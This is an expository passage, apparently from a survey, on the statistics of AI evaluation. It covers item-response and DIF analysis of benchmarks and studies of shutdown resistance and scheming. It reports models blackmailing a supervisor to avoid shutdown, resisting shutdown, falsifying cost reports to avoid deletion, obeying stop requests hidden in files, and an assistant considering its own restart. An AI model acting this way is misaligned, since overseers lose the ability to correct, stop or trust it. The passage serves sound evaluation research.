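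Their HarmBench data cover 81 models and 398 items. The items are 199 direct requests for harmful help, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models had graded each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave full marks. The newest models in the data, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old.

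Before comparing developers, the researchers checked how many separate traits are needed to explain the responses (the dimensionality). They fitted IRT models with different numbers of traits to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%. The log-loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The last column converts it into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the IRT models assigned to the actual responses.

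| IRT model | Log-loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, with a third parameter for passes by chance | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten traits, with no items assigned in advance | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three traits (direct, scenario, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one for each kind of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The standard two-parameter model with one trait fits poorly, though probably not as poorly as its 0.470 suggests. A simpler one-trait model, in which all items have the same discrimination, reached 0.330, so the standard model may have been hard to fit. The fairest comparison is between the best one-trait model, at 72%, and the three-trait model, at 77%. Stewart and colleagues repeated the split five times, and the three-trait model did better every time. But a guess based only on the overall pass rate would get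 about 53%, so a single trait accounts for most of the models' improvement over that guess.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on what it memorized, as Stewart and colleagues point out, and that has little to do with caution. The traits for direct and scenario requests correlated at 0.79, while the copyright trait correlated with them at 0.45 and 0.60. Without the copyright items, separating the other two types improved the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. A score for refusing dangerous requests therefore comes close to measuring a single trait, but the published HarmBench score does not, because it includes the copyright items.

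For the DIF analysis, the researchers required at least eight models per developer, which left 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. The two groups had similar average pass rates, 87% and 89%. The researchers sorted the models into three ability bands and calculated the common odds ratio for each item. They then simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference, recorded the most extreme odds ratio in each set, and chose a strict cutoff that only 5% of the sets exceeded. They also used a looser cutoff for each item, which about 5% of items should exceed by chance.

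| Models matched on | Flagged, strict cutoff | Flagged by logistic regression, strict cutoff | Flagged, looser cutoff | Expected by chance, looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single HarmBench score | 13 | 17 | 94 | about 20 |
| Score on the same type of request | 1 | 2 | 50 | about 20 |
| Score on the same kind of harm | 2 | 5 | – | – |

Under the strict cutoff, 13 items separated OpenAI's models from Anthropic's when the researchers matched models on the single score, but only one did when they matched within each type of request. Under the looser cutoff, the number fell proportionally less, from 94 to 50, and 50 is still more than twice what chance would produce. The narrower matching weakened the differences between developers, but the data don't show that it removed them.

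Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models with openly available ones. The closed models passed 78% of items on average and the open ones 51%, yet no item exceeded the strict cutoff under any form of matching. Two groups can therefore differ greatly in average score without clear evidence that particular items work differently for them.

### Two explanations for the missing flags

One explanation is that the single score mixes several traits. Suppose a model from company A passes 90 of the 100 copyright items and 239 of the other 298, while a model from company B passes 70 and 259. Both pass 329 items in total, so a tester who matches on the total will treat them as equally able. Copyright items will then seem to favor A, and the others will seem to favor B. Matching separately within each type of request removes these flags.

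This explanation still requires the developers' models to differ. If A's and B's models had the same balance of traits, the total would still mix traits, but it wouldn't produce any flags between the companies. The explanation attributes the flags to different strengths in the two companies' models rather than to peculiarities of 13 items.

The other explanation is that narrower matching hides real differences between developers. If one company trains its models to refuse anything related to hacking, they will pass more of the cybercrime items, and their cybercrime score, which comes from those same items, will rise too. A tester who matches models on that score will then find that no item stands out, even though the training had a large effect. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't treat the missing flags as evidence that the developers' models behave alike. The few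 flags that remained after matching by kind of harm were mostly for cybercrime, so there may also be differences within that category.

The two explanations are compatible, and a DIF analysis of these responses can't determine how much each contributes. That may not matter in practice. Someone choosing a model for a security company should look at the results for hacking requests, where both explanations predict that developers could differ, and can ignore the HarmBench total.

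### Families of open models

Researchers who study open models have much larger samples, because thousands of people publish modified versions. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analyzed 1,000 open models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Using Llama models as the reference group and ten ability bands, they found moderate or large DIF in 43% of questions for Mixtral models, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. These percentages count questions whose effects exceeded a size cutoff, while Stewart and colleagues' 13 of 398 HarmBench items passed a strict significance cutoff, so the two results are not comparable. Noise alone can also push many estimates past a size cutoff when a model family is small.

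Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether this much DIF changes the rankings. They used five question-and-answer benchmarks and five model families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They split the models into halves so that no publisher's models appeared in both. They used one half to find the items with the least DIF between families and scored the other half on those items alone, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

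Scoring models on only the low-DIF items hardly changed the overall rankings. But on four of the five benchmarks, it reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other. Random sets with the same number of items and a similar mix of topics and difficulty reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, low-DIF items caused no more reversals than random ones.

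Pairs from the same family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than on random items, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the low-DIF items don't reveal a "true" order of companies. But the study does show that a one-point lead between two families' models often depends on which questions the benchmark includes.

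### Agent tasks

HarmBench and MMLU are not agent benchmarks, because the model only replies to a prompt. No published study appears to have tested agent tasks for DIF or measurement invariance across scaffolds or developers, although internal reports may include such a test.

Hardy and colleagues come closest to such a test with their analysis of HAL, which includes an interaction between task and scaffold. This interaction amounts to uniform DIF with the scaffold as the group. They estimate its overall variance but don't flag individual tasks. They put the probability that this variance exceeds the variance of the interaction between task and model at 84%. Changing the scaffold therefore probably affects which tasks are unusually easy or hard for an agent more than changing the model does, though the one-in-six chance of the reverse is too large to ignore. Their method assumes that all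 tasks discriminate equally well, so it can't detect non-uniform DIF. The additive method of Ge and colleagues gives a task the same difficulty in every scaffold, so it assumes there is no scaffold DIF.

A study of translated benchmarks could serve as a template, because the same models can be tested in two scaffolds just as they can in two languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 102 models on the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on a selection of MMLU questions in seven, and estimated each item's parameters separately in each language. For the mathematics problems, agreement across languages was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means that the items fall in the same order in every language.

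Dhar and colleagues then compared each item's difficulty with that of its English version. On average, 48% of the mathematics problems they tested and 32% of the MMLU questions showed DIF. If translating a problem can change its relative difficulty this often, replacing an agent's tools, file viewer and error messages could plausibly change a task's relative difficulty too.

### Why the tests are harder with models

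The most basic obstacle is the small number of models. Splitting Anthropic's 11 models evenly into three ability bands leaves an average of fewer than four in each. Agent benchmarks often have even less data. HAL has results for 24 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini, but only two ran in both scaffolds, while 13 ran in both on GAIA. Suppose a tester ran a sign test on each of HAL's 165 GAIA tasks, with one attempt per model in each scaffold and a standard correction for testing many tasks. The test would flag a task only if all 13 models passed it in one scaffold and failed it in the other.

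More runs of the same models help less than the same number of independent runs would. Suppose each group of 20 runs in the invented example came from four models with five runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same model was 0.5. The 20 runs would carry about as much information as seven independent ones, and the result would no longer be close to significant.

Four of the 11 Anthropic entries in the HarmBench audit come from just two models, each tested with and without extended reasoning. Different models may not be independent either, since developers reuse data and training methods. The simulations that set the cutoffs treated all entries as separate test-takers, and Stewart and colleagues warn that the resemblance between one developer's models may have inflated the number of flags.

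The problem is worse on public leaderboards. Removing duplicates reduces Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models to 869, which cover only 50 combinations of base family and size. To account for related models, Zheng and Yang kept each publisher's models together in one half of the data and used only one model per publisher and family in their rankings. Contreras repeated the analysis of the 25 models, leaving out one developer at a time. Most of the five traits barely changed, but the wordiness trait looked very different without OpenAI's four models. A single developer's models can therefore be largely responsible for what looks like a general trait.

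Another difficulty is choosing the anchor items, which the tester assumes to be free of DIF and uses to match the groups. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If every item is harder for one group by the same amount d, then

σ(a(θ − (b + d))) = σ(a((θ − d) − b))

The left side describes a test biased against the group, and the right side describes a fair test on which the group has less ability. Both predict the same responses, so no amount of data from that test can separate them. DIF methods can find only items that behave differently from the rest. If a scaffold's system prompt made a model refuse every kind of request more often, a DIF analysis would flag no items.

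Testers often choose anchors by purification, in which they remove the items with the most DIF, match the groups again on the remaining items, and repeat. This works if most items are fair to begin with. Dhar and colleagues instead chose the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. That is reasonable, but it excluded the most stable items from the DIF test, so their 48% corresponds to about 36% of all the mathematics problems. Stewart and colleagues didn't attempt purification, because they doubted that 21 and 11 models were enough for it.

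Contamination also produces DIF. If one company's training data included the solution to a task, its models will pass that task more often than equally able models from other companies. A DIF test may flag the task, but it cannot distinguish contamination from real skill at that kind of work. If the training data included solutions to the whole benchmark, the models' scores rise on every item, and matching hides the problem just as it hides a uniform bias. Newly written tasks are the best check, because an advantage from memorized solutions should disappear on them, while an advantage from skill should remain.

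Differential item functioning (DIF) will be easier to test between scaffolds than between developers. A tester can run the same 30 models in two scaffolds, compare each model with itself on every task, and subtract the average difference between scaffolds to find the tasks that favor one scaffold unusually. Each model has only one developer, so a test for developer DIF has to match different models, and its results will depend much more on the anchor items and on how many independent models each company has released.

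## Shutdown and scheming tests when the prompt changes

If a prompt shifts a model's behavior on every item, a DIF analysis can't detect the effect, but rerunning the test with different wording can. Researchers have done this with tests of shutdown resistance and of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. Changing a sentence or two of the prompt has cut some models' rate of misconduct from around 90% to zero, and has also changed which model looks worst.

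### Blackmail in a fictional office

Many later tests respond to *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues that Anthropic published. It compared models from several developers in fictional workplaces that the researchers had tuned to elicit harm. In the best-known scenario, as Thorstad (2026) describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Claude 4 had access to emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

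Lynch and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent had no stated goal and its replacement would have the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail, so a goal conflict was not necessary for the behavior. The researchers could not tell how much of it came from self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the setup.

If researchers revise a scenario until one model misbehaves, the scenario is a poor basis for ranking models because it is fitted to that model's weaknesses. Another model might behave worse in a scenario that nobody looked for.

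Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals and relied too much on anecdotes, and that research on AI scheming risks repeating both mistakes. The criticism applies more to some uses of these tests than to others. A single case of blackmail refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, and a developer looking for failures before a release may need nothing more. But explaining the blackmail, or showing that one company's models are more prone to it than another's, requires control conditions.

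### One shutdown test with several wordings

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that works to keep AI under human control, found that agents may resist shutdown in virtual environments. Thorstad summarizes the fullest version of the experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems. A model ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it was notified that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

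The table shows how often the three most capable models resisted. Thorstad gives only a range for the first row, and only Grok 4's rates for the last two.

| What the prompt told the model about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Allow it | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Allowing it outranks every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

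Without an instruction to allow shutdown, the rates at which GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown differed by at most 7 percentage points. With a plain instruction to allow it, Grok 4's rate was at least 70 points higher than the others. The instruction lowered GPT-5's rate by at least 88 points and o3's by at least 86, but Grok 4's by at most 23. The interaction between model and wording is therefore at least 63 points, far larger than any interaction between model and scaffold in the coding experiments.

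Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. That conclusion is fair for prompts that mention shutdown, but a company whose prompt doesn't mention it would have found all three models about equally resistant.

Schlatter and colleagues also found more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than in the user's message. This is surprising, because developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority. A tester who fixes the wording but lets its position vary between scaffolds could therefore get different rates of resistance from the same model. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported a demonstration with a physical robot. In the accompanying simulated trials, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown again reduced resistance without eliminating it.

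### Ambiguity or a drive to survive

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about their instructions. The user had told them to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from doing so, without saying which mattered more. The researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions.

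| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Told to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| Same, but told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% when there are no failures in 1,000 runs, and about 0.6% when there are none in 500.

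The 7% in the first row counts only runs in which Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. The DeepMind team counted anything else as a failure, including an attempt to save work first, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful resistance, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

The wording that produced 100% also combined two changes, ranking shutdown above the task and telling the model to keep requesting problems. The researchers added the second instruction because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently as its way of accepting the shutdown. They found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in their environment than their own prompts did. Ranking the instructions may therefore be only part of what helped.

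Each variation counts against a different explanation, and only for the models that took part in it.

| Result | Explanation it counts against | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no resistance after a plain instruction | A drive to stay on that overrides plain instructions | GPT-5, o3 |
| Frequent resistance after a plain instruction | The model had no instruction about shutdown | Grok 4 |
| Frequent resistance even when told that shutdown may interrupt the task | The model did not know that the interruption was acceptable | Grok 4 |
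| Very little resistance when shutdown outranks everything | Resistance whatever the instructions | Grok 4 |
| Full compliance when told of being wiped and replaced | A survival drive that overrides clear instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini |
| Full compliance once the task is finished | Resistance to shutdown regardless of unfinished work | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini |

Ambiguity is a good explanation for the behavior of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, though all three may still have a preference for staying on that is too weak to override a clear instruction. The explanation fits Grok 4 least well, and the DeepMind experiments did not include that model.

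Gemini may also have failed to comply because it treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle. Its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of the runs where it had been told to comply but didn't. The suspicion was reasonable, since the math was easy and the warning dramatic. A model that treats a shutdown message as part of a puzzle may behave differently when an operator really needs it to stop.

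Palisade's researchers say that they never claimed a survival drive and that the models were trying to complete their task, so their remaining dispute with DeepMind's researchers is over how worrying that is. DeepMind's researchers argue that another sentence in the prompt can override a goal the model takes from the prompt, whereas a goal the model carries from one context to the next would be harder to control. Critics reply that staying on is useful for almost any task, so a model could work out the same reason for resisting in every new session. An instruction about shutdown would suppress that one behavior and leave other unwanted shortcuts untouched. One informative test would be to tell the model to follow the user's intent without mentioning shutdown. If this worked as well as the specific instruction, the critics' case would be weaker.

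### Six ways to ask an agent to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature showing whether the request came from its authorized operator. Seven models received six differently worded requests at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

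Overall non-compliance was low, between 0.8% and 3.6% depending on the source of the recordings, and three models accounted for most of it. The table shows those models' non-compliance rates for four of the requests, on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions.

| Request | Qwen 3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench: plain request to stop | 3.5% | 8.0% | 0.5% |
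| Terminal-Bench: production incident | 27.5% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Terminal-Bench: scheduled shutdown | 16.8% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| Terminal-Bench: task cancelled | 2.3% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| SWE-chat: plain request to stop | 18.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| SWE-chat: production incident | 5.6% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| SWE-chat: scheduled shutdown | 4.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| SWE-chat: task cancelled | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek complies least of the three when the request is plain, but Qwen complies least by far when the request cites an emergency. With about 500 responses per cell, that reversal is probably real. For production incidents on SWE-chat, Kimi ranks above Qwen by less than two points, which could easily be chance.

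Qwen's pattern also changes with the setting. On Terminal-Bench it was nearly eight times as likely to disobey the emergency request as the plain one, but on SWE-chat it disobeyed the plain request more than three times as often as the emergency one. The wording was the same in both, so no ranking of the six requests holds in every setting. The tasks may not explain the difference, because the SWE-chat sessions ran in Claude Code, delivered the request differently and used different scoring rules.

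Biyani and colleagues ran the same requests as plain, unauthenticated text before they added the signature check. They also hid a stop request in files and query results that the agent would read during a task. An agent that obeys a hidden request fails the test, because anyone who can edit a file could then halt it. These are the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Disobeyed, with signature check | Disobeyed, without it | Stopped for hidden requests |
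|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is only 0.43. Anthropic's Fable 5 is the most compliant of the seven models with the signature check and the third least compliant without it. The other columns suggest that Fable 5 tends not to act on messages it can't authenticate, which is useful in an agent that reads untrusted files. The 23% alone could be misread as resistance to shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the first two columns, but it also obeyed most of the hidden requests.

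Doubts about authority don't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had verified the signature. In some of these cases, the model's explanation was that the task came first. But in 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses with a usable explanation, the model accepted the request and then chose the option to postpone, apparently by mistake.

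The scoring rule also affects how the models rank. Biyani and colleagues put replies that neither stop nor continue the work, such as empty or malformed ones, in a separate category. On Terminal-Bench, that category includes 20% of DeepSeek's replies and 6% of Fable 5's. If a tester counted everything except a proper stop as a failure, DeepSeek (28.5%) would do worse than Qwen (26.1%), and Fable 5 would drop from first place to fifth, just behind Kimi.

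### Prompts from real products and prompts written to provoke

*Understanding when and why agents scheme* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, March 2026) applied the same approach to scheming. The researchers varied three features of the agent (the model, the system prompt and the tools) and three of the environment (what was at stake for the agent, how closely people would check its work, and how much its work would influence the outcome). Their four settings gave the agent opportunities to preserve itself, acquire resources, or protect its goals from change. The agent could complete every task honestly.

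With ordinary prompts, the models almost never schemed, even when every incentive was at its highest. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed in 3 of 100 runs in one setting. The agent had to report on costs, noticed that deleting itself was the cheapest option, and falsified the figures. Three runs are weak evidence that Gemini differs from the others. If two models had the same low rate and schemed three times in total, all three cases would come from the same model about a quarter of the time.

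The researchers then added passages to the system prompt that encouraged agency and persistence. Some came from earlier safety tests and had been written to provoke misbehavior. Others came from commercial products such as the coding tools Cursor and Codex. The passages from safety tests raised Gemini's rate from 3% to 91% and led Grok 4 to scheme in all four settings, at rates of 3% to 20%. Most of the commercial passages had hardly any effect, but one from Comet, an AI web browser, raised Gemini's rate to 59%.

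The researchers used Gemini with the Comet passage to study the other factors, because a decrease can't be detected when the rate is already near zero.

| Gemini 3 Pro Preview with the Comet passage | Scheming rate |
|---|---|
| Original setup | 59% |
| Without the file-editing tool | 7% |
| Without any tools | 63% |
| Without the threat of deletion | 3% |
| With little influence on the outcome | 7% |
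| With all incentives low | 1% |

The effects of deletion and influence make sense if the agent is responding to incentives. The effects of the tools are harder to explain, because removing one tool nearly eliminated the scheming and removing all of them brought it back. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 responded differently, scheming less when they had tools. Closer oversight sometimes increased scheming, by up to 25%. Hopman and colleagues attribute this to association rather than strategy, because telling the agent that someone would review its work also drew its attention to the chance to alter it.

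The researchers measured these effects on one model with one passage, which they picked because it produced a high rate. The 59% may therefore be a little too high, and the same changes might affect another model differently.

A later study with ordinary prompts also found low rates. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office and engineering tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Each task had eight versions that differed in one respect at a time. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

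Blocking the official procedure raised the rate most, from 1.9% to 17.6%. Replacing a clear prohibition with vague language added 4.8 percentage points. Saying that the task was critical added nothing, which is compatible with the large effect of the deletion threat in the other study, because a task can be critical to the user without any threat to the agent. In two of the eight versions, the rules permitted the shortcut, and the reported differences imply that about 18 of the 86 cases behind the headline rate come from those versions.

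Gemini models stand out in both studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro took forbidden or tempting shortcuts in 16.7% of these runs but disobeyed at most 1.1% of authenticated shutdown requests, so neither "rebellious" nor "obedient" describes its behavior in general. Gemini models may act readily on whatever text is in their context, whether a Comet passage, a hidden request or an operator's order. This guess fits all the results, but nobody has tested it directly, and the studies used different versions of the model.

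Evidence from real use is still mostly anecdotal. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI research assistant that learned from a Slack conversation that an update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked for a missing access key, which it used to complete the move to the new setup. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI safety researcher, said this was not misalignment but that a habit of preparing for shutdowns could make other incidents worse. We can't estimate a rate from this story without knowing how many agents learned of a shutdown and did nothing.

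### Scenarios selected for misbehavior

Other studies report much higher rates, largely because of how they chose their scenarios. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios with four factors that can be switched on or off: a long-term goal, pressure, strategic hints and oversight. It tested five models that are now old, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With every factor off, models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Adding a long-term goal to the prompt raised this to between 74% and 81% for the four models with published figures.

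The comparison between settings is informative, but the baseline isn't an estimate of how often agents scheme, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a goal and a hint. Many of the baseline cases could also be false alarms. Against human labels, the language model that judged the runs had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. This combination is possible only if the judge labeled every run in the sample as scheming, including the 17% that people had labeled as not scheming. The figures are therefore no evidence that the judge can recognize a run without scheming.

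The ranking depends on the prompt here as well. When the prompt gave only a goal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed slightly more often than o1 (76% against 74%). With detailed hints, o1's rate rose to 98% and Claude's fell to 69%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, used a program to rewrite each dilemma until it was sharp enough. Most of their ten models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. However, the agents chose from a list in which half the actions were harmful, so a model choosing at random would have picked a harmful action half the time. These rates and the near-zero baselines of Hopman and colleagues can both be correct because they measure different things.

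### No disposition or a narrow one

When a model's rate of misbehavior falls from 90% to zero after a change of wording, the model may never have had a disposition to misbehave, or it may have one only under certain conditions. The drop alone doesn't show which is true. An instruction that forbids resistance might remove the tendency or only mask it, and a prompt that provokes scheming might reveal a tendency or just lead the model to play a role.

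Evaluators can test for a conditional disposition by stating the condition in advance and checking whether it predicts something new. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a plausible disposition is "when a shutdown would interrupt unfinished work and nothing says which comes first, try to finish the work". This predicts that the models will comply if the shutdown comes after the work, and they did every time. It also predicts that they will comply when the prompt clearly ranks the shutdown against the work, and they did. A narrow conditional disposition, of the if–then kind that psychologists found in children, describes these models better than "resists shutdown" or "has no tendency to resist".

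Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 59% rate with the Comet passage is probably reproducible, since chance alone would move a rate based on 100 runs by only about 10 points either way. But no simple condition explains why the rate is high with all the tools, low with one of them removed, and high again with none. Until someone finds a rule that predicts the result for a new set of tools, the finding can be claimed only for that configuration.

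A narrow disposition can matter a great deal to the people it affects. Suppose that one product in a hundred has a prompt that makes its agent scheme 59% of the time, and the other 99 have prompts that never do. The average across all 100 products is about 0.6%, but users of that one product face the 59% rate. They need a test that uses the product's own prompt and tools. A developer who wants to know the worst a model might do also has a reason to use prompts written to provoke scheming, as long as nobody reports the result as the model's usual rate.

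The six shutdown requests differ in who is asking, what reason they give and how urgent they sound, so any of these could explain Qwen's 27.5% for a production incident. An experimenter would have to vary each feature separately to find out which.

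## Varying twelve features of the environment at once

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) report an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They wanted to know which features of a scenario increase "unsanctioned behavior", in which a model acts on its own in ways that violate norms or people's intentions. They varied twelve features separately, setting each at random in every run, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 environments.

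Most of the environments simulate office jobs. In one, an assistant chooses which Slack messages a chief executive will see, and hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant counts as unsanctioned. In another, a user asks for an email opposing a purchase of graphics processors, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. Three environments come from the study that produced the blackmail scenario. GPT-5 judged each run against a description of that environment's unsanctioned act. The newest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are about a year old.

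| Feature | What varies | Values | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the agent a goal | 2 | Strategic |
| Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario have goals that conflict with the agent's | 2 | Strategic |
| Threat | Replacement, another threat, or none | 3 | Strategic |
| Oversight | Whether a person will review the agent's actions | 2 | Strategic |
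| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its aim | 2 | Strategic |
| Reasoning privacy | Who can supposedly read the agent's reasoning | 8 | Strategic |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | From encouraging creativity to a detailed ban on misconduct | 5 | Non-strategic |
| Independence instruction | From acting alone to deferring to people | 5 | Non-strategic |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | 6 | Non-strategic |
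| Filler | How much irrelevant content the environment contains | 2 | Non-strategic |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | 8 | Non-strategic |
| Reasoning tag | The label around the agent's written reasoning | 8 | Non-strategic |

The strategic features affect whether an unsanctioned act would make sense for an agent pursuing its own goals. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the division as a judgment call.

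### Estimating twelve effects from one dataset

These features have 7,372,800 possible combinations. The researchers ran each model-environment pair about 2,485 times on average, so even without repeats they could have tried only about one combination in 3,000 for each pair.

They didn't need the rest, because they set each feature independently of the others. Goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, or about 1,860 of the 2,485 in an average pairing. Apart from chance, those runs have the same mix of threats, dates and instructions as the 620 or so without a conflict, so the difference between the two groups estimates the effect of the conflict. The researchers can divide the same 2,485 runs by each of the other features, such as oversight or filler, so every run contributes to all twelve comparisons.

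Political scientists use the same method in surveys. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) analyzes experiments in which people rate alternatives with randomly varied attributes, and shows that a fully randomized design identifies the effect of each attribute. Testing several features together can also require far fewer participants than testing each one separately. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven therapy components that needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of any one component. Seven separate trials of that size would need about 4,400.

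Running every combination, as Liu did with five agent components, also allows a researcher to measure every interaction. Running a planned fraction of the combinations takes fewer runs but makes some effects impossible to separate. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment* tested 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to an audit report, so it could not separate the effect of each change from an interaction among the other five. Setting features at random avoids such fixed pairings, because an interaction then correlates with a main effect only by chance. But each estimate is still an average over the settings that the researchers chose. For instance, the agent had a goal in 89% of runs, so the estimated effect of a threat comes mostly from runs with a goal.

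Järviniemi and colleagues tested few interactions between features. They checked whether efficacy mattered more when the agent had a goal, when nobody was watching, or under particular reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions. They had little data for such tests because only 11% of runs had no goal instruction and only 15% had an ineffective act, so about 41 runs in an average pairing had both. They expect interactions to be smaller than main effects, but in experiments by Hopman and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview responded erratically to losing its tools, which suggests that this isn't always true.

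### Measuring effects as odds ratios

The researchers fitted a logistic regression:

ln(odds of an unsanctioned act) = b(model, environment) + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the twelve features, and each c is the amount a setting adds to the log odds. Each pairing of a model with an environment has its own intercept b. When the researchers analyze several models together, they use the same c values for all of them.

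The intercepts are necessary because the overall rates differ so much. In one environment Claude Haiku 4.5 committed the unsanctioned act in 89% of runs, while GPT-5 never did in 793 runs. The intercepts absorb such gaps because each combines the main effects of its model and environment with their interaction. The c values then depend only on differences between runs of the same model in the same environment.

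Raising c by a given amount multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, called the odds ratio. The first two rows of this table show why the researchers prefer the odds ratio to a difference in percentage points.

| Change in rate | Odds before | Odds after | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 1/99 = 0.010 | 5/95 = 0.053 | 5.2 |
| 50% to 54% | 50/50 = 1.00 | 54/46 = 1.17 | 1.2 |
| 5% to 10% | 5/95 = 0.053 | 10/90 = 0.111 | 2.1 |
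| 96% to 98% | 96/4 = 24 | 98/2 = 49 | 2.0 |

The first two changes are both four percentage points, but the first makes a rare act five times as common, while the second hardly changes the frequency of a common one. Odds ratios are also symmetric between the two outcomes, so going from 96% to 98%, which halves the number of runs in which the model behaves properly, gives about the same odds ratio as going from 5% to 10%.

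Someone dealing with the consequences may still prefer percentage points, since either four-point increase means four more incidents per hundred runs. Odds ratios are also easy to misread. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, explains an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate. This is about right for a rare act, which would go from 2% to 3%, but an act that already happens half the time would go only from 50% to 60%.

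### Why the researchers measure changes

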